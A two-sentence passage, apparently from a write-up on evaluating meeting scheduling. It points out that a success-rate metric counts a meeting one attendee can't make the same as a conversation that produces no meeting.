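The success rate does not show how many people a failed meeting left out. A meeting time that one attendee can't make counts the same as a conversation that ends with no meeting.
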